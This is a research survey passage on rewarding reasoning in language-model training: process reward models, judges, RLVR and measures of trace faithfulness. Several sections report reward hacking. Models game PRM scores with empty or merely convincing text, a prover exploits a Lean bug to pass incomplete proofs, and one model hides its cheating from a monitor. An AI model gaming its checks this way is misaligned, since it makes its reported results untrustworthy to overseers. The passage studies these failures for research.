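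The prompt also affected the results. When Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, random rewards still raised one version's accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They conclude that the effect of random rewards depends on the starting model and the information in the prompt, and that such training can help a model use abilities it already has. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that ordinary RLVR changes a model's outputs but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, considers it unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

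The spurious-reward experiments measured accuracy rather than validity or faithfulness, but they affect how to interpret studies of those two properties. Wen and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both relied mainly on Qwen2.5 models. If random rewards can make such a model reason in code more often, they might also make its traces more valid, or less important to its answers. Comparing the model before and after RLVR can't separate this from the effect of rewarding right answers, but a control run with random rewards could. Without one, Wen and colleagues' best evidence is the AIME 2025 result, because the model cannot have memorised those problems and Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards clearly outperformed the others on them. This doubt also applies less to the increase in valid traces that Schumann and Riezler measured on AQuA, because they trained a Llama model.

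## Tests of the models that score reasoning

A process reward model (PRM) can avoid rewarding invalid reasoning that reaches a right answer only if it gives the invalid steps low scores. Researchers have tested PRMs by using them to choose among solutions, by editing solutions to see whether the scores change, and by training a language model on the scores alone. The PRMs take only text as input, so these tests concern whether the reasoning is valid or the answer correct, not whether the reasoning is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

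### Choosing among many solutions

The best-known evidence for scoring steps comes from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). A model wrote many solutions to each problem, a scorer ranked them, and a program checked the final answer of the top-ranked one. This design is called *best-of-N*, where N is the number of solutions. Because the model that writes the solutions stays fixed, any difference in accuracy comes from the scorer.

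"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared two scorers built from GPT-4. One was trained to predict whether a solution's final answer was right. The other, a process reward model (PRM), was trained on PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels of individual steps. It scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities it gave to each step being correct. On 500 problems from MATH, the PRM picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time. The answer-trained scorer did only slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common final answer without a scorer. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions sampled per problem.

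The PRM also did best on 234 questions from exams released after GPT-4's pretraining data ended. Choosing among 100 solutions per question, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained scorer and 61.3% for majority voting. On the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, the answer-trained scorer did worse than majority voting.

The two scorers had learned from different data. OpenAI mostly showed its annotators solutions that had wrong answers but that the current PRM rated highly, since these revealed the PRM's mistakes. The answer-trained scorer learned from about ten times as many solutions, which were not selected this way. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human annotators. They trained each small scorer on one of three kinds of label: the large PRM's judgment of each step, its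 judgment of the whole solution, or an automatic check of the final answer. Step labels worked best at every amount of data, and the large PRM's whole-solution labels were clearly better than the answer check.

Step labels have two advantages over the answer check. They show where a mistake is, and they show when a right answer has a mistake behind it. Comparing step labels with the large PRM's whole-solution labels isolates the first advantage. Lightman and colleagues prefer that comparison because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of right answers with wrong reasoning, but they invite readers to decide for themselves. The answer check is the more relevant baseline for judging RLVR, because RLVR uses it.

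Best-of-N is an indirect test of whether a scorer recognises valid reasoning. The program that grades the chosen solution checks only its answer, so a scorer that picks trace B, which cancels the 6s in 16/64, gets full credit. Lightman and colleagues also chose not to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result doesn't show what happens when a model learns to raise the score.

### Editing a solution to see whether the score moves

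A *perturbation test* examines more directly what a score depends on. Researchers change one thing in a solution or its question, then score the solution again. Rewording trace A's division by 16 should not change its score. Replacing the division with cancelling the 6s should lower the score, even though the answer is still 1/4.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed or replaced parts of a scorer's usual input. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight solutions to each problem in four sets of maths questions, and a larger scoring model chose among them. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions. Without a scorer, the small model was right 24.8% of the time.

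| What the scorer saw | Answer-trained scorer | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Full solution, no question | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Full solution with another problem's question | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Without the question, both scorers kept more than two thirds of the improvement they had brought. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is consistent, and that they do much less to check whether it follows from the question. (The "causality" in their title is this link between question and solution. They did not test whether a trace caused a model's answer.)

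The results support the weaker conclusion that both scorers seem to use the question when they have it but manage fairly well without it. If they ignored the question, they would have done equally well when given the wrong one, but they lost their entire benefit. Solutions usually repeat the numbers in the question, so a person could also check much of the work without seeing the problem. Doing well without the question is still a weakness if the scorers rely too much on how a solution looks by itself. In the synthetic maths experiments of Puduppully and colleagues, about half of the invalid traces with right answers looked flawless to anyone who didn't have the problem.

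In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, separately on edits that keep a solution's logic and edits that break it. GPT-4o made the edits to solutions from ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. Both PRMs give scores from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen PRM | Average change, Skywork PRM |
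|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the steps shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Substitute another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of style barely affected either PRM's scores, which is the correct behaviour. False assumptions affected the two PRMs' scores very differently, and the Qwen PRM's average combines many solutions that lost nearly their whole score with a substantial number that lost almost nothing. The paper is inconsistent about substituted questions. According to its text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalised them and the Qwen PRM largely failed to, but in its summary table, the source of the figures above, the Qwen PRM has the larger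 average drop.

Tiwari and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that PRMs detect fluent writing better than sound logic. Part of the difference between the two PRMs may instead come from what their scores measure. The Qwen PRM is meant to identify the first wrong step, while the Skywork PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and a false assumption doesn't necessarily lower that chance. In one example, the edit adds an assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20, and the solution then continues as before. A small drop is reasonable if the score estimates the chance of success, but it makes the score a poor guide to whether the reasoning is valid. This explanation doesn't work for substituted questions, because a solution to a different problem will almost never give the right answer.

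Other changes in presentation affect scores more than rephrasing does. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) edited 4,687 solutions by adding redundant steps, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, or inserting words such as "clearly". They then counted how often a PRM's score rose by more than 10%. Adding redundant steps raised the score by this much for 47.6% of solutions with the Qwen PRM but only 11.8% with the Skywork PRM. Reordering steps did so for 21.5% with the Qwen PRM and 30.2% with the Skywork PRM.

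These figures can be consistent with the near-zero changes that Tiwari and colleagues found, because the measurements differ. Shihab and colleagues count a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 as inflation, and the average change can stay near zero while individual scores rise and fall. The step scores are also combined differently. Shihab and colleagues analyse the case where a solution's score is the average of its step scores. If four steps average 0.6 and someone adds four restatements that each score 0.9, the average rises to 0.75. Tiwari and colleagues used the Qwen PRM's lowest step score, so padding a solution this way would not raise its score.

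Some of the changes in score after reordering may also be justified. Three annotators checked 500 of the edited solutions and found that 11.3% of the reorderings among them had damaged the reasoning or the answer. Shihab and colleagues removed the faulty edits they found, but nobody checked most of the others by hand.

### Training on the score alone

A small flaw in a scorer may do little harm when the scorer ranks ordinary solutions, but reinforcement learning trains a model to produce more of any kind of text that scores too highly. Tiwari and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, using GRPO with a PRM's score as the only reward.

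With a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The trained model had learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached its maximum of 1 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model ended up giving the same one-sentence response to every problem, a statement that it would solve the problem step by step.

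That sentence gets a high reward from the Qwen PRM because it contains no mistake, which keeps its lowest step score high, and the reward includes nothing for making progress or giving an answer. Setlur and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they used success probabilities as rewards, and their model learned only to rephrase the question. A model rewarded for correct steps needs some other incentive to finish the problem.

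For the Skywork run, Tiwari and colleagues tried to separate style from content. They had the trained model solve problems from the 2025 AIME and then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, but only 0.472 once they had rephrased the solutions. Rephrasing therefore removed

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

of the gain. The rest survived the change of wording, but accuracy on the training problems had stayed near zero, so there is little reason to attribute it to sound reasoning.

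Rephrasing had lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average, compared with 0.17 here. The comparison is loose because the earlier test used the larger Skywork PRM. Still, it suggests why a scorer can pass a perturbation test and fail in training. The test uses ordinary solutions, whereas training favours wordings that the scorer overrates. Some PRMs also give high scores to flawed solutions when an optimiser chooses text to add, but the training result is more relevant in practice because nobody was trying to attack the scorer.

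The experiment was likely to fail because AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size. An accuracy of 3–4% means about one right answer out of the 30 problems in a year's competition. The model could seldom raise its score by solving a problem, so it had little to learn except how to look convincing. On easier problems, the same PRMs might also have reinforced correct solutions. The experiment also gave no reward for a correct final answer, which the empty sentence would not have earned. The results are good evidence against using these PRMs as the only reward, but much weaker evidence against combining them with an answer check.

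Researchers have tried to fix this by training the PRM on mistakes designed to fool it. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against each other, one as a generator and the other as the PRM. The generator rewrites a correct step and gets +1 if the result is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM gets +1 for each right judgment and −1 for each wrong one. As the PRM improves, the generator has to make subtler mistakes to fool it.

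Juneja and colleagues report that using this PRM to guide other models raised their accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest existing PRM. The gain was smaller for the largest model, at 1.3 points. A program labels rewritten steps as right or wrong by comparing them with a reference solution, so the PRM also learns from the program's labeling errors. The study judged the PRM by the accuracy of the models it guided, so we don't know whether it would hold up better as a training reward.

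### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some scorers, called *judges*, write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Companies use them to compare two responses to a request, often where no program can check the answer. A reward based only on whether a judge's verdict matches a person's preference is also an outcome reward.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges give the same reasons as people. They broke each expert's written explanation into separate points, such as "response A exceeds the length limit". Each judge listed five reasons, and another language model matched them with the expert's points, using each reason at most once. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of the expert's points that the judge's reasons cover.

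OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini matched the experts' choice of response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models correctly chose response B. The rationale from o3 cited response A's excessive length and its failure to name the product. The rationale from o3-mini cited B's emojis and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters as strengths, and it matched none of the expert's four points.

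The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. A judge can make a sound point that the expert left out, and two experts would not list exactly the same points either, so this score doesn't mean that 60% of the model's reasons were bad. Comparing the judges' scores is more informative than looking at the absolute number.

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO. One reward depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied the verdict reward by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the expert's, with more credit for matches early in the list. The table also shows how many of a judge's reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other.

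| Training reward | Rationale consistency, general tasks | Rationale consistency, creative writing | Reasons that only praise one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 17.8% |
| Verdict only | 0.21 | 0.17 | 62.0% |
| Verdict × reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.05% |

The combined reward and the verdict-only reward led to nearly identical verdict accuracy during training. With the verdict-only reward, judges stopped doing careful checks and relied on easier cues that predicted the experts' preferences about as well. But on two separate benchmarks, the larger of two judges averaged 84.6% accuracy with the combined reward and 80.3% with the verdict-only reward. When Wang and colleagues used each judge to train another language model, the combined reward also led to better creative writing. The main drawback of the combined reward is that people must write down their reasons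 as well as their preferences.

Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". AI safety researchers usually reserve that term for a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later, which these experiments don't test for. Rationale consistency also doesn't measure faithfulness, since a judge could list the expert's reasons but base its verdict on the number of emojis. In one of their experiments, a judge rewarded only for its reasons learned to write good ones and then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

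*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models rarely reached right answers on MATH-500 through invalid reasoning, but when comparing two responses, they often chose the right one while giving a critique unlike the human critique. The paper's explanation is that a judge choosing between two responses is right half the time by guessing, while a maths problem has so many possible answers that a guess is rarely right. In the theorem by Wen and colleagues, β is the chance that invalid reasoning gives the right answer. For a choice between two responses, β starts at about 0.5.

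### Learning to find mistakes from verdicts alone

A judge that marks maths solutions right or wrong can get much better at checking them even when training rewards only that verdict. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* supports its theoretical argument with experiments in which a judge reasons in writing, then labels each step of a solution and predicts whether the final answer is right. GRPO rewards only that prediction, so the step labels could all be wrong without affecting the reward.

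On ProcessBench, a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. The F1 score combines the judge's accuracy on solutions with and without errors. Training on 3,200 solutions raised the score of a Qwen3 judge with 4 billion parameters from 60.3 to 85.2. A process reward model (PRM) with 72 billion parameters, trained on step labels, scored 78.3. OpenAI's o1-mini, with no special training for the task, scored 87.9.

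The answer labels contained enough information to improve step judgments, but the judge had to write out its checks to make much use of it. In a comparison with another version of the Qwen3 model, verdict training raised F1 by 13.9 points when the judge reasoned first and by only 0.7 when it gave labels straight away. Earlier methods that derive step scores from answer labels without written reasoning did much worse even with 197,000 solutions, reaching an F1 of 45.3 at best.

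A judge built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at predicting whether answers were right, but its ability to locate mistakes peaked early and then declined. It apparently learned to tell that a solution was wrong without finding where. A version of the same model first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both. On tasks where an AI agent uses tools, average gains in locating the first error were only 2.5 to 5.4 points. An agent can fail by leaving out a necessary action, so there may be no wrong step to locate.

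These results fit those of Wang and colleagues if the important difference between them is how much careful checking improves the verdict. A judge of a long calculation has few reliable clues to whether the answer is correct apart from the calculation, so better checking earns more reward. But people's preferences between two pieces of writing are partly predictable from length, format and tone, so a judge that relies on those can earn almost as much reward as one that checks carefully. This is the same gap between α and β, but for the judge's reasoning instead of the solver's.

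Training raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's F1 for locating mistakes by 25 points but barely improved its best-of-N results. When choosing among eight solutions, it picked a right answer 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after. A perfect chooser would have reached 78.1%. Best-of-N results can therefore be similar even when scorers differ greatly in how well they judge steps.

### Scoring answers and steps in other subjects

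*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared answer-level and step-level scorers in 14 subjects, including law, health and physics. Each type came in two forms, one that outputs only a number and one that writes out its checks first. In mathematics, number-only step-level scorers beat number-only answer-level scorers, in line with Lightman and colleagues. Across the 14 subjects, the two number-only scorers were about equal. Answer-level scorers that wrote out their checks did best overall, while step-level scorers that did so were not competitive.

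Label quality is one likely reason. People labelled the steps in the maths data, but a language model labelled them in the other subjects, whereas answer labels came from comparing each final answer with the known one. When Lee and colleagues corrupted some of the human step labels, PRMs that output only a number got much worse. PRMs that wrote out their checks were less affected, but Lee and colleagues had trained them only on written checks that agreed with the step labels. This filter removed many long solutions, which left the PRMs poorly prepared for them.

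Long solutions are harder for PRMs because wrongly flagging a single step can lead them to reject a correct solution. If a PRM accepts each correct step 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it accepts every step of a correct 20-step solution 67% of the time, but only 36% of the time for a 50-step solution. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a PRM's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the error of an answer-level scorer need not. In their experiments, PRMs lost more accuracy on longer solutions.

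A scorer trained only on whether final answers are correct might learn to recognise the right answer and ignore the reasoning. To test this, Lee and colleagues kept the last step of each maths solution and replaced all the earlier ones with steps from other solutions. The scorers' accuracy fell sharply, especially for larger scorers. This shows that the scorers depend on the earlier steps, but they could react to steps from the wrong problem without being able to detect a subtle mistake.

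PRMs did especially badly on solutions that contained a wrong step but reached the right answer, which made up 15.3% of the ProcessBench solutions. Lee and colleagues describe these as cases where the model recovered from a mistake, and count a PRM as wrong if it rejects them. That is fair when the solution corrects its mistake. But their definition also covers solutions like trace B, where the mistake is never corrected and the answer is right by luck, so their test penalizes a PRM for correctly rejecting trace B as invalid.

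## Experiments that reward the reasoning as well as the answer

Models trained on a PRM's scores alone have learned to write empty or merely convincing text, so most researchers who reward reasoning also keep the answer check. Some add a reward for valid steps, and others add one for traces that the answer depends on, which is closer to faithfulness. Success at one doesn't guarantee the other, because an answer can depend on an invalid step, as in trace B, or not depend on a valid one, as in trace C.

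### Rewarding claims that a program can check

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, rewarded valid steps in chess, where an engine can check much of what a model writes about a position. They first fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 synthetic traces. Each trace lists three candidate moves and, for each, whether it captures a piece or gives check, how play might continue, and the chance of winning. The traces share a fixed format, so a simple program can extract their claims and compare them with the engine's analysis.

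The models then trained with GRPO on the reward

format score + answer score + λ × (weighted average of the claim scores),

where λ sets how much the claims count. The answer score is the estimated chance of winning after the chosen move, so it depends only on the final answer. A numerical claim gets full credit if it is close to the engine's value and loses credit as the error grows. The weights shift during training towards the kinds of claim that the model still gets wrong.

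The table compares this method with GRPO using only the format and answer scores. Win-rate error is the average gap between the model's stated chance of winning and the engine's. Consistency is how often the model chose the move it rated highest in its trace.

| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96.1% |
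| Qwen3-8B, answer reward | 53.4% | 45 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, answer and claims | 53.6% | 22 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuned only | 21.5% | 35 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answer reward | 54.1% | 73 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answer and claims | 54.5% | 29 points | 98.5% |

Training on the answer alone more than doubled accuracy but made the written analysis much worse. By the end of training, the Llama model's output contradicted its own figures in nearly 70% of positions. The Qwen model also began to analyse the same move repeatedly, and the average number of different candidate moves per trace fell from 2.20 to 1.65. Rewarding the claims as well as the answer prevented these problems without reducing accuracy.

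The fall in consistency is also evidence against faithfulness. If the model had used its written win rates to choose a move, as the traces imply, it would have chosen the move with the highest win rate. High consistency wouldn't show that the model used them, because it could choose a move first and then give that move the highest win rate. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the models' written claims affected their moves.

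These measures closely resemble what was rewarded, so some improvement was to be expected. For a more independent check, Kim and colleagues had three language models rate traces from equally accurate models on a scale of 1 to 5. The Qwen model trained on claims averaged 3.42, and one trained only on answers averaged 2.58. However, the answer-trained model was not trained on the synthetic traces, so their tidy format may explain part of the difference.

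The same method worked on GSM8K with a 600-million-parameter model. Here the program checked whether each written calculation was correct and whether the answer agreed with the end of the trace.

| Training | Right answers | Correct calculations | Answer agrees with trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Fine-tuned, then answer reward | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Fine-tuned, then answer and claims | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

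According to the paper's abstract, answer rewards degraded both arithmetic and consistency, but in its table arithmetic improved slightly and only consistency fell. The gain from rewarding claims is large whichever is correct.

Checking claims is still weaker than checking reasoning. A program that checks only calculations would accept Trace B, because 16/64 does equal 1/4, and miss the illegal cancellation. It would also accept the face-mask solution that Uesato and colleagues found, because 6 × 2 does equal 12, even though the reason for multiplying was nonsense. In chess, the engine can check that a move leads to a good position, but not that the model's stated reasons support that conclusion.

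*MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medical question answering. Training on answers alone made responses more correct but lowered their score for factual support by 0.43 points. An overall quality score still rose from 3.42 to 3.65, so it alone would not have shown this drop. With an added reward for support from the evidence, the factual-support score rose from 2.82 to 4.55. The paper calls factual support "faithfulness", but it concerns whether the evidence backs the text, not whether the model used the text to reach its answer.

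Requiring the reasoning to support the answer doesn't always help. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* describes an experiment in which image-and-text models got credit only when the answer was right and the reasoning trace supported it. Some training prompts included a correct caption or a correct piece of reasoning. The models learned to follow these because doing so met both conditions, but they did not learn to tell good reasoning from bad.

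### When the derivation is the answer

When the task is to prove a theorem, the proof is the answer, so rewarding a correct answer also rewards valid reasoning, but the proof is difficult to grade.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, then used it to train a proof-writing model. A grader can correctly give a bad proof a low mark but cite faults that aren't there. DeepSeek therefore added *meta-verification*, a check on the grader's criticisms, and reports that this removed most of the invented faults. DeepSeek also rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems in its proofs before submitting them.

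As the proofs improved, they became harder to grade. DeepSeek used more computation to grade difficult proofs and trained the grader on the resulting labels, without human annotators. This lets both models keep improving, but because the new labels come from language models, a mistake that the grader consistently overlooks could persist through every round.

Formal proof checkers avoid this risk for proofs written in their own language. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains how the best known one, Lean, works. The user states a theorem and writes *tactics*, which are commands that transform the current goal into simpler ones until none remain. Lean converts the tactics into a complete formal proof, and a small trusted program called the *kernel* checks it. For example, a Lean proof that 16/64 equals 1/4 can rest on dividing the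 top and bottom by 16, but not on cancelling the 6s, because no rule of arithmetic permits that.

Lean can also supply a process reward, since it reports the first tactic that fails. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses this feedback to reward individual tactics as well as complete proofs. It motivates the reward by assuming that a proof cannot recover after its first error, so the chance of success rises as the model adds correct tactics and drops to zero at the first mistake. Unlike most step labels, Lean's labels need neither human annotators nor another language model, but a tactic that Lean accepts may not help complete the proof.

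The reward depends on the software around the kernel as well as on the kernel itself. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that writes Lean proofs, exploited a bug in an older version of Lean. Lean normally warns when part of a proof is missing, but one tactic could suppress the warning, so incomplete proofs appeared to pass. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) identifies at least three of DeepSeek's claimed proofs that relied on this bug and had not passed the ordinary kernel check. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) gives examples of cruder tricks, such as proving an easier theorem under the same name or assuming something false. The usual remedy is a stricter program around the kernel that confirms the theorem is unchanged and lists every assumption behind the proof.

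Even a perfect proof checker enforces only the validity of the formal proof. It does not check the reasoning a model writes before the proof, which may run to pages. The model could have found the proof through that reasoning, recalled it from training data, or tried tactics until one worked.

### Combining a PRM with an answer check

Most reasoning in prose has no program to check its steps, so researchers have looked for ways to use PRMs without letting models exploit them. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal and colleagues use the PRM only when every response in a group has a wrong answer, because GRPO then learns nothing from the answer reward. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, they use ordinary GRPO with the answer check alone.

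The method values each step by adding its own PRM score to the scores of all later steps. The step's advantage is this value minus the average over all steps in the group, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a group contains two failed attempts to simplify 16/64. One is trace D, which correctly reaches 2/8 and then makes a mistake, so a PRM scores its steps 1 and 0. The other gets both steps wrong, and both score 0. The four step values are then 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct step in trace D has an advantage of +1.73, and the other three steps each have −0.58.

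Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in several ways and tested each version on six sets of maths problems. The table shows the average of each version's six accuracy scores.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with answer check | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, which corrects a bias in GRPO | 26.6% |
| PRM score for the whole response, no answer check | 10.0% |
| The same PRM score, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
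| VeriGate's step values, no answer check | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The paper reports an improvement of about 20% over GRPO, but this figure averages relative gains and comes mostly from one small test. The absolute gain is 3.0 percentage points, and 1.6 points for a model with 7 billion parameters. Most of the benefit comes from restricting when the PRM applies. With that restriction, even the crude method of scoring the whole response improves from 10.0% to 26.7%, and VeriGate's step values add about one more point.

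To test for reward hacking, Agrawal and colleagues scored solutions to very hard problems with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd, that was not used in training. The model trained on whole-response PRM scores averaged 0.51 with the training PRM but only 0.03 with Math-Shepherd. VeriGate averaged 0.20 with the training PRM and 0.14 with Math-Shepherd. This smaller gap is good evidence that VeriGate exploited its PRM less, but weaker evidence that the reasoning became more valid, because Math-Shepherd learned to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. Both models also answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly.

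VeriGate does little about right answers with invalid reasoning. If traces A to D form a group, some answers are right and others wrong, so the PRM is never used and trace B gets the same advantage as trace A. *Beyond Correctness*, by Ye, Yu and colleagues, describes a method that addresses this case by discarding some responses before each update. It keeps right answers whose steps have high average PRM scores and wrong answers whose steps have low ones. If the PRM gives the illegal cancellation a low score, trace B could be discarded. Trace D might be discarded too, in which case its correct first step would not be penalised. The PRM's scores never enter the reward, so the model has less to exploit. Ye and colleagues report better intermediate steps and accuracy more than 4% higher than with methods that add process and outcome rewards together.

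### Rewarding dependence on the trace

Rewarding valid steps does nothing to discourage trace C. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, who introduced CIR and SR as measurements, also tried them as rewards that might make models use their traces. For each response, Yu and colleagues trained on either

answer score + β × CIR

or

answer score + α × SR.

To save computation, the researchers cut the trace at ten evenly spaced points instead of after every token. Setting α and β to 1 gave the best results.

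The CIR reward changes how GRPO treats the four traces for 16/64. Suppose CIR is 0.4 for traces A, B and D, which the model relies on, and 0 for trace C. The rewards for A, B, C and D are then 1.4, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.4, and their average is 1.05. Before scaling, traces A and B are 0.35 above the average, trace C is 0.05 below it and trace D is 0.65 below it. Training now discourages the model from deciding its answer in advance, as in trace C, but still reinforces the illegal cancellation in trace B as strongly as the correct division in trace A.

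Yu and colleagues found that the added rewards raised CIR and SR, with accuracy about the same as with the answer reward alone. Training on either measure generally improved the other. The method needed no expert traces. On tasks where the model almost never succeeded at first, the rewards didn't reliably raise accuracy, since they contain no information about how to solve the task.

A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its trace, because the second model could then solve the problem itself. Yu and colleagues tested for this with a stricter version of SR that also deletes any paraphrase of the question. The improvement remained, so copying can't explain all of it. They also checked the traces for concrete steps, calculations and varied wording, but an invalid trace can have all three.

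### How models can game a measure of dependence

*CRoS*, by a separate group, reports much worse results with the same CIR reward. Yu, Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and gave the CIR bonus only when the answer was right. Accuracy on new puzzles of the same kinds was 32.5%, close to the 34.5% with the answer reward alone. On five unfamiliar kinds of puzzle it was 34.2%, compared with 41.8% for the answer reward and 37.0% before any training. The larger gap on unfamiliar puzzles may explain why the two groups disagree, since the first group mainly tested models on the tasks they had trained on.

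Traces were also shorter with the CIR reward, averaging 316 tokens compared with 1,890 for the answer reward, and another model judged 31% of their steps informative, compared with 52%. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned to leave out useful information, so its answer became closer to a guess and changed more easily when they cut the trace.

Another possible reason is the CIR formula, which gives a low score to a model that finds the answer early and then checks its work. Such a model can easily raise its score by dropping the checks.

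A different measure, called Adding Mistakes, inserts an error into the trace and rewards the model if its answer changes. Under this reward, the share of traces containing words that signal self-correction, such as "wait", fell from 18% to 12%. On one arithmetic puzzle, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. The reward favors models that don't correct mistakes, because an inserted mistake is more likely to change their answers.

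Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried a simpler bonus on a model that decides whether to join a conversation or stay silent. Right decisions earned 30% more reward if cutting the reasoning short would have changed them. Because there are only two options, the bonus goes to a model that would have decided wrongly without the rest of its reasoning. A model can therefore earn it by leaning towards the wrong choice until the end. The bonus changed the quality of the decisions by no more than the variation between repeated runs. Mendi and Bent also warn that removing a trace can switch a model into a different way of working. A changed decision may therefore show that the model needs some reasoning text, whatever that text contains.

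If a model developed a private code, its trace could determine the answer completely and still be useless to a reader. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward traces that carry more information about the output, which could encourage such codes. To keep the meaning of words roughly as it was before training, they also penalise the model when the same trace starts to lead to different outputs. In an experiment with a model that had learned to hide its cheating, using both together made the cheating easier for a monitor to detect, and helped much more than rewarding longer traces. Without the penalty, the monitor caught more cheating but raised about five times as many false alarms.

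### Scrambling the steps

Yu, Chen and colleagues designed CRoS to avoid rewarding models for withholding information. Instead of cutting the trace or adding errors, CRoS puts its lines in a different order. A frozen copy of the model from before training then calculates how likely the original answer is:

CRoS score = log-probability of the answer after the original trace − average log-probability after two scrambled versions.

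A high score means that the order of the steps matters. The method ranks right answers to the same question by this score and gives each a bonus or penalty based on its rank, while wrong answers get neither.

To compare the measures, Yu, Chen and colleagues took a sentence that gave away the answer and inserted it at different points in a trace. Depending on the sentence's position, a measure based on cutting the trace short ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, while CRoS ranged only from 0.07 to 0.12.

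The next table shows the results of training with each reward. The second column of figures is the share of right answers that had a valid trace, as judged by another language model. "Followed hint" is how often models followed hints planted in the prompt, and "admitted it" is how often the trace acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer.

| Added reward | Accuracy, unfamiliar puzzles | Valid traces among right answers | Followed hint | Admitted it |
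|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.0% | 43% | 10.6% | 20.2% |
| None (answer only) | 41.8% | 43% | 13.9% | 18.8% |
| CIR | 34.2% | 42% | 19.1% | 10.7% |
| SR | 43.8% | 37% | 10.6% | 13.3% |
| Adding Mistakes | 43.0% | 42% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| CRoS | 46.8% | 42% | 21.8% | 34.0% |

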